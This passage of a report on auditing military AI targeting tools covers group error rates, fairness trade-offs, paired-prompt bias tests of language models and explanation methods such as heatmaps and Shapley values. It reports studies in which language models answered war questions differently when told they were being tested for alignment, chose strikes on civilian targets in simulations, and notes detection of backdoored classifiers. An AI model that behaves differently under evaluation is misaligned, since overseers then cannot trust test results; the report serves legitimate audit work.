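An average over all conditions can hide where a gap comes from, so the next table splits the same 10,000 civilians by lighting condition, with Wilson intervals in brackets.

| Light | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 80 of 9,000, or 0.9% (0.7 to 1.1) | 3 of 300, or 1% (0.3 to 2.9) |
| Dusk | 15 of 500, or 3% (1.8 to 4.9) | 17 of 200, or 8.5% (5.4 to 13.2) |

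There is no visible gap between the two groups' error rates by day. At dusk the error rate rises for both groups, and group B's is almost three times group A's. Dusk examples also make up 40 percent of group B's data, compared with 5 percent of group A's. If B had the same mix of day and dusk as A, its overall error rate would be 1.4 percent instead of 4 percent.

The 4 percent is the risk that group B faces if its members really are outdoors at dusk that often, and the limit should apply to this figure. The 1.4 percent shows that most of the difference in the averages comes from when people are outside. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on detecting people on railway tracks, also recommends testing each group under the mix of conditions typical for that group.

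Testing many combinations risks false alarms. With 24 combinations and the usual 5 percent significance level, there is a 71 percent chance that at least one gap will look significant even if none is real, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5 percent by the number of tests. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) compared how often software changed its prediction when only a simulated person's skin tone changed. Several pairs of skin tones showed significant differences before the correction, but almost none did after it. The models may have had no consistent skin tone bias, or the simulated people may have been too unrealistic to reveal one.

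A strict correction also makes real gaps easier to miss, which is a poor tradeoff when the error can kill someone. A better approach is to treat a gap that is significant before correction as a reason to film more people in that combination, then test for it again using only the new footage.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The comparison so far has used error rates among civilians, but an analyst looking at a red box wants to know how likely the marked person is to be a fighter. Precision, also called positive predictive value, measures this as the share of marked people who really are fighters. False positive rates, miss rates and precision usually can't all be equal across groups, though it would seem fair if they were.

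Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the formula that connects them:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of people in the group who are fighters, and the miss rate is the share of fighters left unmarked. The formula follows from counting. Out of N people, the software correctly marks p × N × (1 − miss rate) fighters. For every correct mark there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Multiplying these two numbers gives the number of civilians wrongly marked, and dividing that by the number of civilians, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate.

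If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, because the false positive rate is then proportional to p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate. Suppose a drone films 10,000 people in a town where 2 percent are fighters and 10,000 in hills where 10 percent are, and marks 80 percent of the fighters in both places.

| Kept equal | Area | Fighters marked | Civilians wrongly marked | False positive rate | Precision |
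|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Town | 160 of 200 | 40 of 9,800 | 0.4% | 80% |
| Precision | Hills | 800 of 1,000 | 200 of 9,000 | 2.2% | 80% |
| False positive rate | Town | 160 of 200 | 98 of 9,800 | 1% | 62% |
| False positive rate | Hills | 800 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 1% | 90% |

If precision is equal in both places, a civilian in the hills is more than five times as likely as one in the town to be wrongly marked. If the false positive rates are equal instead, a red box in the town is wrong almost four times as often as one in the hills. Both measures can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the software makes no mistakes. Chouldechova studied a score that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend, where the base rates in the data were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

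Setting different thresholds for different groups can shift the inequality from one measure to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with two groups whose base rates are 50 and 30 percent. At a common threshold of 0.50, their false positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 percent. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 makes the rates almost equal, but only by raising that group's rate to 26.9 percent, and it reduces the group's precision from 68.5 to about 54 percent. In a targeting system, equalizing the rates this way would put more civilians at risk.

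### Which measure matters for which task

Since the measures conflict, the force has to decide which of them to limit. That depends on what happens after the output.

| Task | Limit this for every group | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon attacks what it marks | False positive rate | Civilians wrongly marked per mission |
| An analyst reviews marked people | False positive rate | Precision in each area |
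| Planners count civilians near a target | Miss rate for civilians | Average error in the count |
| A weapon holds fire when people surrender | Share of surrenders missed | Results for each way of surrendering |
| Staff decide where to send an unarmed drone | Precision | False positive rate |

For attacks, the false positive rate should come first because it measures the risk to a civilian. The law protects each civilian individually, so a herder should not have to accept a higher risk of attack because more fighters live nearby. Users also need to know the software's precision in each area, because an analyst who learned in the hills that nine out of ten boxes are right will trust the software too much in the town.

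*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that false positive rates are a misleading measure of fairness because they depend on who is in the group as well as on how good the predictions are. For example, if the auditor added 500 members of group B who were at home, and the software marked none of them, the group's rate would fall from 4 to 2 percent without making any herder safer. The auditor can guard against this by deciding in advance how to sample civilians from the planned area of use, and by reporting the number of people wrongly marked as well as the rate. False positives still matter in targeting because each one directly endangers a person, even if their rate may be a weak guide to a group's welfare in court.

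Setting a maximum error rate for each group is also better than requiring equal rates. In the railway example from *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, the system may miss a person in at most 1 of 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people in 1 of 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people in 2 of 100 million. The reason to reject the system is that it exceeds the limit for dark-skinned people, not that the two rates differ 200-fold. If both rates were below the limit, a gap would be less urgent but still worth explaining.

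The same reasoning applies when a change helps everyone but widens the relative gap between groups. In the earlier example of phone records, adding a second proxy cut the share of innocent migrant workers flagged from 50 to 30 percent, and the share of other civilians flagged from 10 to 1 percent. The new rule is better because it puts fewer civilians in both groups at risk, but it is still unacceptable for targeting, since flagging 30 percent of innocent migrant workers would fail any sensible limit. The ratio between the groups' risks rose from 5 to 30, while the difference fell from 40 to 29 percentage points, so reporting only one of these measures would be incomplete.

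### What studies of person detection have found

Most studies of unequal detection concern cars. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) found that all 24 leading methods of the time missed children more often than adults, but found no significant differences between men and women. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight newer detectors on four datasets and compared their results by gender, age and skin tone. The miss rate was on average 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Children's smaller size in the image probably explains part of the gap, which is equally dangerous whatever its cause.

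The later evidence on ethnicity and skin tone is mixed. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* found generally small gaps in detecting people in ground-level photographs, with slightly better results for darker skin. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labeled 16,256 images by perceived ethnicity and sex and found that software detected Black people's faces notably less often. Leaving Black people out of the training data also increased the disparity more than leaving out any other group. The results may differ because one test covered whole people and the other only faces. Neither result is a safe guide to detection from a drone, where a person may fill only a few pixels, as *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* notes.

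Posture may matter more from the air. At a threshold of 0.25, Khoshkdahan and colleagues' eight detectors missed people with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often on average than people in mid-stride. Hiding a joint of the lower body raised the miss rate by 21 points, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. If market traders usually stand still behind low stalls, such software would miss them more often than passers-by, even if it had learned nothing about traders. An auditor should therefore record what people in each group typically do, as well as which group they belong to.

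No drone study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report error rates by age, sex or ethnicity. The available results compare imaging conditions. In clear daylight, Vinaykumar and Kamasani's three detectors missed 21 to 26 percent of people in images from high altitude and 11 to 12 percent in images from lower altitude. One detector found 39 percent of people in simulated smoke but only 6 percent in simulated dust, although both reduced contrast by almost the same amount. Sun glare on water mainly added false alarms, which rose from 33 to 655 for one detector.

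Results from real searches are worse. Venkat and Anjali describe an earlier study of the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad, in which a detector and a program that looks for anomalies processed 18,759 drone frames. Neither program produced a useful lead. The detector missed some of the searchers and marked vegetation and rocks as people. In footage from a police search over forest, fewer than 3.5 percent of the alarms from anomaly detectors were correct. These programs were not military, and a force may have better software. But these results show why good results on a standard dataset can't replace testing where the software will be used.

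### The published figures for Maven

In the best-known comparison between Maven and human analysts, reported by Bloomberg in February 2024, people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. A week after the project's first combat trials began in 2017, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of buildings with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The tasks and sensors were different, so the two figures don't show that Maven became less accurate.

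No newer numerical comparison appears to be public. NGA gave no figures when it said that its models match or exceed human performance, and Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. The 2024 figures are old for software that has changed so much, and they did not include false positives or results for different groups of people.

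They also measure recognition of objects, which is only part of identifying a target. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected the claim. A test of object recognition would count this detection as a success because there was a vehicle, even if Barakat's account is right and the detection led to a misidentification.

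According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards, so the same error rate would now produce five times as many wrong targets.

### Testing language models with paired prompts

A language model in a planning tool produces text instead of boxes, so an auditor needs another way to compare groups. The usual method is to write two prompts that differ only in the group named and see whether the answer changes. For example, the auditor might write 200 reports of armed men near a village, each in two versions that name different communities, and ask the tool whether to recommend a strike.

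Suppose the answer is the same for 160 pairs. In 30 pairs the tool recommends a strike only when the report names community B, and in 10 only when it names community A. If the name had no effect, the 40 changed answers should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2 percent of the time. The name therefore almost certainly affects the recommendation. The auditor should run each prompt several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

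A model's answer can change after even a harmless edit. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) gave language models reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon and swapped the actors, such as replacing "police" with an unidentified armed group. In the Cameroon reports, Llama 3.2 changed its classification after 11 percent of the swaps. It also did so after 27 percent of neutral edits, although there were so few of these that the uncertainty interval ran from 8 to 55 percent. Without the neutral edits, an auditor might have mistaken the 11 percent for bias.

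Muki and Owolabi also compared the models' labels with those in a human-checked database. Their results show why an auditor has to separate differences in outputs from differences in errors. One model labeled Nigerian events as violence against civilians 31 points less often when state forces were involved. Its error rates for state and non-state actors were nearly equal, so much of the gap may reflect real differences between the events, although Muki and Owolabi call it selection bias. There is much stronger evidence of bias in another model, Mistral 7B, which failed to recognize violence against civilians 22.5 points more often when state forces had committed it.

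The auditor therefore needs to know what an unbiased answer would be. If all the relevant facts are in the prompt, changing the name of a community should not change the recommendation. An unbiased answer is harder to define for countries, because their conduct differs. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) used records of the UN Security Council as a reference. One test took resolutions that the Council had adopted, told four models that a veto had blocked them, and asked which permanent member was responsible. None had voted against, so an unbiased model should not have favored any one member in its answers, but the answers concentrated on Russia. Across five tests, the models generally portrayed China and Russia as more opposed than the reference did, and the United States, Britain and France as more supportive.

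An audit should also change one thing at a time. *PowerBench* (2026) tested whether 24 models were more willing to help one country act against another. Swapping the user's country with the target's changed both at once. In the control requests, the effects of these two changes were about equal and canceled out, so an auditor who looked only at the swap would have missed both.

Evidence about targeting itself is thin. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated air crises with three language models, changing only the region (the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East). The choice of model mattered most. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.5 strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.9, while the region made no significant difference. However, Gemini attacked targets with both civilian and military uses 1.8 times as often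 in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. The experiment had only ten runs for each combination of model and region, so it could have missed smaller effects, and newer models may behave differently.

A model's answers can also change when the prompt mentions testing. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models with it. Paired prompts should therefore look like the unit's real requests and leave out any mention of fairness or testing. The auditor can run a second set with such a mention to measure its effect.

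## Choosing what to explain, to whom and how

Auditors look for patterns across many outputs of the drone classifier, while an analyst may have only seconds to judge one red box, so the same explanation will rarely suit both. It therefore makes sense to list who will use the explanations and what they must decide before choosing a method.

### Who needs to know what

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a large program on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. DARPA (2025) lists the questions that users should be able to answer, including why the software produced an output, why it didn't produce a different one, when it fails and how to correct an error. Matt Turek, who managed the program in its later years, notes in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that developers use explanations to change a system, service members use them to make and justify decisions, and regulators want to see that the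 pattern of decisions is defensible.

For the drone classifier, the needs might look like this:

| User | Time available | Question | Form of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds | Is this red box right? | The original image with the decisive area highlighted, and a warning when confidence is low |
| Commander | Minutes | Does the software work in this place and at this hour? | Error rates for the area and conditions, and a list of known failures |
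| Legal adviser | Minutes to hours | What evidence shows that this person is a lawful target, and how old is it? | Provenance, and the features that raised the score |
| Tester | Weeks | Does the model rely on features that it shouldn't use? | Shapley values, counterfactuals and similar training examples over many cases |
| Investigator | Months | Why did the software mark this person, and would it do so again? | Saved inputs and model version, rerun with changes |

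How much a commander has to understand is open to debate. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, asks whether commanders need to know how each part of an AI system connects to the others. They probably don't, but they do need to know what kinds of people and objects the software will mark, including those it will mark by mistake. The campaign organization Article 36 argues that users can't predict what a weapon will do unless they understand it well enough.

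### Heatmaps

A heatmap colors the parts of an image that most affected an output. A common method, Grad-CAM, works on convolutional neural networks, which process an image through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter responds. As *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the method needs no change to the model and no retraining. It gives each feature map a weight, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative results to zero:

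weight of map k = average over the grid of (change in score / small change in map k)

heat at a point = max(0, Σ weight of map k × value of map k at that point)

Suppose one feature map in the drone classifier responds to long thin objects and has a weight of 0.5 for "fighter", while another responds to baskets and has a weight of −0.3. Over a man's shoulder the maps have values of 0.8 and 0.1, so the heat is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.37. Over the basket in his hand the values are 0.1 and 0.9, which gives −0.22, but the heatmap shows this as zero. The analyst therefore can't see that the basket lowered the "fighter" score. To show evidence against that label, the software needs a second heatmap for "civilian". Real feature maps seldom have such clear meanings.

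The heatmap's coarse grid is also a problem in aerial images. If a model divides an image 640 pixels wide into 20 columns, each square is 32 pixels across. A person 15 pixels tall shares a square with a shadow and some ground, and the heatmap can't separate them. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM's maps of targets in radar images are incomplete and lack detail. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) found that heatmaps of satellite images were much harder to interpret over deserts than over rainforest, where they picked out rivers and the edges of water. The model in that study learned to link images with locations, so the result only suggests that heatmaps from person detectors may be hard to interpret in dry hills.

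An auditor who cannot see inside a model, for example because the supplier keeps it closed, can use RISE instead. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records the model's score each time. A region gets a high value if the score tends to be high when that region is visible. RISE takes longer than Grad-CAM because the model has to process every altered image.

### The harpoon on the fishing boat

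HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB used RISE in the case of the fishing boat and its harpoon. In their scenario, a submarine's periscope camera finds three vessels. The software labels two of them civilian but can't classify the third, so it displays a warning for the officer to analyze it. To show that this is technically realistic, they ran a real classifier on a photograph of a whaling ship. The classifier gave 28 percent to "training ship", which they treat as a fairly civilian class, and 20 percent to "patrol boat", a military one. The RISE heatmaps showed that the rigging had raised the civilian score and the harpoon had raised the military score.

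In the story, the officer zooms in on the bow, recognizes a whaling harpoon and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat. The submarine dives to avoid a collision. The software's threat analysis depends on the officer's conclusion. With the same range, course and speed, the software predicts a collision risk if the vessel is a fishing boat and an attack if it is a warship.

The heatmap shows the officer where to look and which evidence to discount. Once the officer knows that the "weapon" is a harpoon, the military score loses its main support. But the officer recognizes the harpoon from their own knowledge of boats. Someone who had never seen a whaling harpoon might take it for a deck gun, and the highlighted bow would then make a wrong attack more likely.

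The heatmaps also can't show that the correct class was missing from the classifier's options. The classifier was trained on the 20 most common classes in a database of naval ships, and HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB suspect that its training data included no whaling boats. The low confidence scores were a better clue that the class was missing. An officer who saw only the confidence warning would probably have zoomed in anyway, so a trial would have to compare officers with and without heatmaps to test whether the heatmaps help. The example uses one specially chosen photograph and an invented officer.

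An auditor can do more with the finding than the officer can, by painting the harpoon out of many photographs of whaling boats and measuring how far the military score falls and how many boats change class. If the effect is large, every community that hunts whales faces a higher risk of having its boats misidentified as military.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a score among named features. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. The drone classifier scored the man at 0.83. Suppose three features raised his score: a long object on his shoulder, the dusk light, and the group he was walking with. The auditor runs the model on every combination of these features, replacing any that are absent with something ordinary, for example by painting out the object.

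| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Object | 0.30 |
| Dusk | 0.15 |
| Group | 0.20 |
| Object and dusk | 0.60 |
| Object and group | 0.53 |
| Dusk and group | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.83 |

The Shapley value of a feature i is the average amount that it adds, over every order in which the features could appear:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of the other features, |S| is its size and v is the model's score. The sum runs over every possible S. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when it contains one feature and 1/3 when it contains two. For the object, this gives:

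1/3 × 0.20 + 1/6 × 0.45 + 1/6 × 0.33 + 1/3 × 0.43 = 0.34

The same calculation gives 0.20 for dusk and 0.19 for the group. Together with the starting score of 0.10, they add up to 0.83.

The 0.20 for dusk should worry an auditor, because the time of day is no evidence that a man is a fighter. The auditor can average these values over all the civilians in each group to see whether dusk explains why the software marks more herders.

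The results depend on what replaces an absent feature, so the auditor has to record that choice. The number of combinations also grows quickly, to more than a million with 20 features. The widely used SHAP software therefore estimates the values from a sample of combinations. A related method, LIME, makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the results. Demichelis (2024) points out in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that the papers introducing LIME and SHAP both relied on people to judge whether the explanations made sense.

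SHAP works best with a short list of meaningful features. In another of HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's scenarios, software tracks people and vehicles near a military camp, and SHAP shows that speed and direction made a track look threatening. For a group approaching on foot, the software assigns about equal confidence to running and playing. The officer turns a camera on them and sees children. The display helps by showing which information is missing.

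### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the table of scores, removing the object lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.40, too low for a red box. Subtracting the object's Shapley value from 0.83 would wrongly give 0.49, because Shapley values divide the effects of features that work together among those features. An analyst who wants to know what would have happened without the object needs the counterfactual.

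Usually, more than one change would have altered the result. The man would have scored 0.53 at noon and 0.60 if he had been alone, so either change would also have removed the box. The analyst can look at the object again. The auditor and the legal adviser should care more about the effect of dusk, since the same man with the same object would not have been marked a few hours earlier.

A counterfactual shows what would change the model's output, but not whether that output is correct. Even if the model would not have marked the man without the object, the object may be a rifle and he may be a fighter. The edited image must also be realistic, because crudely erasing the object can leave a smudge unlike anything in the training data, and the new score may then reflect the smudge.

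### Similar training examples

Software can also explain an output by showing the training images most similar to the new one. If the three closest "fighter" images all show soldiers with rifles at dusk, the analyst can compare them with the man on the screen, and a tester may notice that one of them is mislabeled.

In the DARPA program, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare used software to select examples that taught radiologists looking for collapsed lungs how an algorithm made its decisions. Turek reports that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. This ability helps people know when to distrust software, but a drone operator who can predict what the classifier will mark may still not know who is a fighter.

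### Models simple enough to read

Developers can build a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, instead of explaining a complex one afterwards. Some image models use a compromise called a concept bottleneck, which *xAI-CV* (2025) lists among the main approaches. The model first scores concepts that people have named, such as "rifle" or "uniform", and then calculates its output from those scores alone. An analyst could change "rifle" to "shovel" and see the new output. However, the step from pixels to the "rifle" score would remain as hard to explain as before.

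A rule can be easy to understand and still be bad. The rule from the phone example, which flagged everyone with a prepaid phone and a recent change of address, takes a few seconds to understand, but only 11 percent of the people it flagged were fighters. Because it is so simple, a legal adviser could see its weakness without technical help.

Developers sometimes train a small, readable model to imitate a complex one. This surrogate can give testers a rough picture of the complex model, but it may differ from it in exactly the unusual cases that matter. Marijan quotes scholars who call this kind of result "ersatz understanding".

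### Confidence and calibration

A confidence score is quick to read, which suits an operator, but it helps only if it is calibrated, so that about 75 of every 100 people who score 0.75 really are fighters. The auditor checks this by sorting the red boxes by score and counting the fighters in each range, separately for each area or group. The counts for the drone classifier might be:

| Score range | Average score | Fighters among those marked in town | Fighters among those marked on grazing land |
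|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.75 | 75 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.85 | 51 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.95 | 38 of 40 | 32 of 40 |

The expected calibration error summarizes the mismatch:

error = Σ (people in range / all people) × |share of fighters − average score|

In town the error is zero. On the grazing land it is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.15, or about 26 percentage points. Pooling the two areas would give an error of about 13 points and hide how badly the scores mislead an analyst working on the grazing land. The developers can correct the displayed numbers for each area without retraining the model, but they have to repeat the check whenever the share of fighters in an area changes. It also follows from Chouldechova's formula that calibrated scores don't equalize false positive rates.

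A model's confidence scores are least reliable for kinds of objects that were not in its training data. The whaling boat triggered a warning because its two highest scores were low and close together. If it had scored 90 percent for "patrol boat", the officer would have received no warning.

### Provenance and written reasoning

Provenance records show where evidence came from and how old it is, which no analysis of a model can reveal. If an old database entry did cause the strike on the school in Minab, the date of the entry might have alerted someone, but a heatmap would have been useless. A legal adviser who has to verify a target needs to see the sources and their dates, and an investigator needs the model version, the threshold and the name of whoever approved the output. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's designs also log every confirming click, so that an investigator can see which updates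 the officer acknowledged.

The record has to cover every step from detection to recommendation. In the camp scenario, one component finds movement, another classifies it, another assesses the threat and a set of rules recommends a response. An explanation of the recommendation is of little use if the error happened in the classification. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB say that explaining the components in combination is highly challenging.

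Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary words, which makes it the easiest explanation to read, but an auditor has to test whether the text reflects what produced the answer. Users can rely more safely on the parts they can check. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe a chat assistant that retrieves the rules of engagement before it answers. When an enemy vehicle stops near a school, the assistant reports that the vehicle is not an eligible target and refers to the relevant procedure, which a legal adviser can look up. In the same scenario, a second assistant reports that a convoy has become a valid target, which presents a legal judgment as if it were a sensor reading. Such a tool would be safer if it showed the rule and the observed facts and left the conclusion to people.

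### What DARPA's explainable AI program found

DARPA called for proposals in 2016 and chose 11 teams to develop explainable software, plus one to study the psychology of explanation. It assumed that the most accurate models were usually the hardest to explain, and hoped to give developers better options for trading accuracy against explainability. Some outsiders expected more of explainable software. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggested that developers could program a weapon to attack only if its own explanation met certain criteria.

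About 12,700 people took part in the teams' experiments, although researchers supervised only 1,900 of them. According to Turek, people preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. A display that users like may therefore not help a hurried analyst, so a force has to test displays with its own operators.

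The program had clearer successes in testing software. People using an explanation tool were better than automated systems alone at finding "poisoned" classifiers, in which an attacker has hidden a trigger that causes wrong outputs. The psychology team had hoped to build a computational model of how people understand explanations, but this proved too ambitious. One of the development teams, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), concluded that developers have to tailor explanations closely to the situation.

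### What military projects do now

Other armed forces followed DARPA's lead. Mohan (2022), in *Managing Expectations*, describes a Swedish defense research project meant to help soldiers understand AI systems and help developers find flaws in them, a call for papers from the Indian Navy, and a British policy that adopts understanding as a principle of military AI. She found no public measures of progress for any of these efforts.

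DARPA's newer program, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning, so that people can follow a proof of how the software reached a result. DARPA (2026) lists the "kill web", the network that links sensors to weapons, among the possible uses. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, Grosof (2026) presents CLARA as exploratory work on new foundations, so it is unlikely to affect fielded systems soon.

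DARPA promises that CLARA will provide "strong explainability to humans". In DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), an applicant asked whether logical proofs would be enough to show this, or whether teams should plan for the ethics reviews required for experiments on people. DARPA replied that it did not expect teams to need such reviews, except for the program's independent evaluators. Given the earlier program's findings on mental effort, auditors should not accept a proof as understandable until its intended users have tried to use it.

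Official commitments to explainability have weakened. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), the West Point professor Scott Sullivan notes that NATO's first AI strategy included explainability as a principle, while the revised strategy set no goals for achieving it. A US-led declaration on military AI calls for transparent data sources and documentation but does not mention explainability.

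### Whether a reliable system needs explanations

Some experts think that a force needs to know only how reliably a system works. A distinction in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), published by the UN institute UNIDIR, helps clarify the dispute. Predictability means that a system does what people expect, while understandability means that it does so for intelligible reasons. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020) adds that it was unclear how to measure or enforce suitable levels of either.

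In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that predictability is what matters in use. Soldiers have long used missiles that home in on radar signals, and they need to know when these work and when they fail. Wood sees no value in an autonomous weapon explaining itself during a mission, because nobody is there to read the explanation. An explanation beforehand would have to list every situation the weapon might meet. Where a person supervises the weapon, a short explanation may leave out the decisive factor, and a full one takes too long to read. Wood also fears that explainability could become a formality, leading forces to give complex systems to poorly trained users.

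Human judgment is opaque too, and so are animals. Wood compares an opaque weapon to a combat dog, whose handler can predict its behavior better than an animal psychologist could. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own pet, but doubts he could teach this skill in writing. Such familiarity depends on feedback, which a handler gets by watching the dog. But an analyst often never learns whether a marked man was a fighter. A supplier may also replace the model every few weeks, so experience with one version can mislead users of the next.

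William Boothby, a former senior legal officer in the Royal Air Force, argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that people also make mistakes, but others can usually find out what went wrong and learn from it, which may be impossible with an unexplained system. A fault in a model also affects every unit that uses it, whereas one analyst's prejudice affects only the cases that analyst sees.

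Boothby also asks whether good test results are enough if the software may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons. Suppose the drone classifier relies on dusk and the force tests it where fighters do move at dusk. It will score well, then fail when a new curfew changes everyone's habits. Wider testing could reveal this, but only if somebody thought to test at noon, and Shapley values would give the tester a reason to do so. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects AI weapons to share the hidden failures of self-driving cars, so it is risky to assume that the tests covered everything important.

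The case for explanations rests largely on the law. Sullivan argues that a commander can't reasonably judge whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, or verify a target, without knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the software weighed it. The argument is more convincing about the information than about the weighing. An analyst who can see in the video that a man is firing a mortar has verified the target without knowing anything about the model. But if a system gives someone a high score because of phone records, the analyst may have nothing to look at, and the features behind the score are then the only starting point for a check. A force that can't provide those features should not use the score to select targets.

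Boothby thinks commanders may assume that the systems issued to them are lawful within the stated limits, and expects states to demand more trustworthiness where errors would do more harm. Much of the burden therefore falls on the people who test and review the software. If they approve it without knowing why it errs, commanders have weak grounds for trusting it.

The two camps disagree less about the use of explanations in investigations. Wood accepts that explanations are valuable to designers and to anyone who has to find out why a system misbehaved, so his argument is no reason to leave them out of an audit. He also assumes that forces act in good faith and set their weapons to avoid false positives. Reports that officers lowered Lavender's threshold on days with too few targets give auditors reason to check that assumption, although the Israeli military rejects the account that includes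 them.

### The claimed cost in accuracy

Explainability lowers accuracy mainly when developers replace a complex model with a simpler one. Opponents of strict requirements often argue that explainable models are less accurate, and Mohan describes simple models as limited in what they can do and says that the trade-off remains a central problem. Heatmaps, SHAP and counterfactuals don't change the model, so they take computing time and users' attention but don't reduce accuracy.

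DARPA's program also found that explanation methods sometimes made software more accurate. One method, Guided Zoom, compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the model used in training, and corrects the answer if they don't match. Turek reports that accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on photographs of birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. These are small gains on clear photographs, so they don't show that accuracy would also rise on drone footage of people.

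To measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model for its own task, a force can train a readable model and a complex one on the same data and compare their errors for each group. If the readable model wrongly marked 2.2 in every 100 herders and the complex one 2.0, the force might accept the extra errors to have a model that legal advisers can check. If the figures were 8 and 2, the readable model would put four times as many herders at risk, and the force should keep the complex model and explain it by other means.

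## Checking that an explanation reflects what the model did

People tend to accept an explanation that matches the reason they would have given themselves, and a false explanation can match it as easily as an accurate one. For example, a heatmap that highlights a man's rifle will convince most analysts, even if the model flagged him because of the dusk light around him.

A heatmap centered on a tank would look right to an analyst even if the classifier also relied on the background. Experiments on MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles that researchers have used since DARPA and the US Air Force's research laboratory released it in the late 1990s, show how large that reliance can be. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, a classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent when researchers removed the background, almost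 as low as when they masked the vehicle itself (27 percent). In another, a network that saw only backgrounds still identified more than 40 percent of the vehicles. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) used Shapley values to measure how much each part of the image contributed to the scores of six models. The background contributed 24 to 44 percent, and in two of the models it contributed more than the vehicle.

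Akter (2026) points out in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that a heatmap can cover more of a tumor without the classifier relying on the tumor any more than before. To find out what a classifier relies on, the auditor has to change something, such as part of the image, and measure the effect on the output.

### Scrambling the model

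The simplest test replaces the numbers that the model learned in training with random ones. The randomized model can't recognize fighters, so its heatmaps should differ from the originals. If they look the same, the heatmaps depend on the image rather than on what the model learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) scrambled image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the heatmaps after each step. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but Guided Backprop, another common method, produced the same maps however many layers they scrambled. Those maps resembled what an edge detector produces, which is a simple program that traces outlines without any training.

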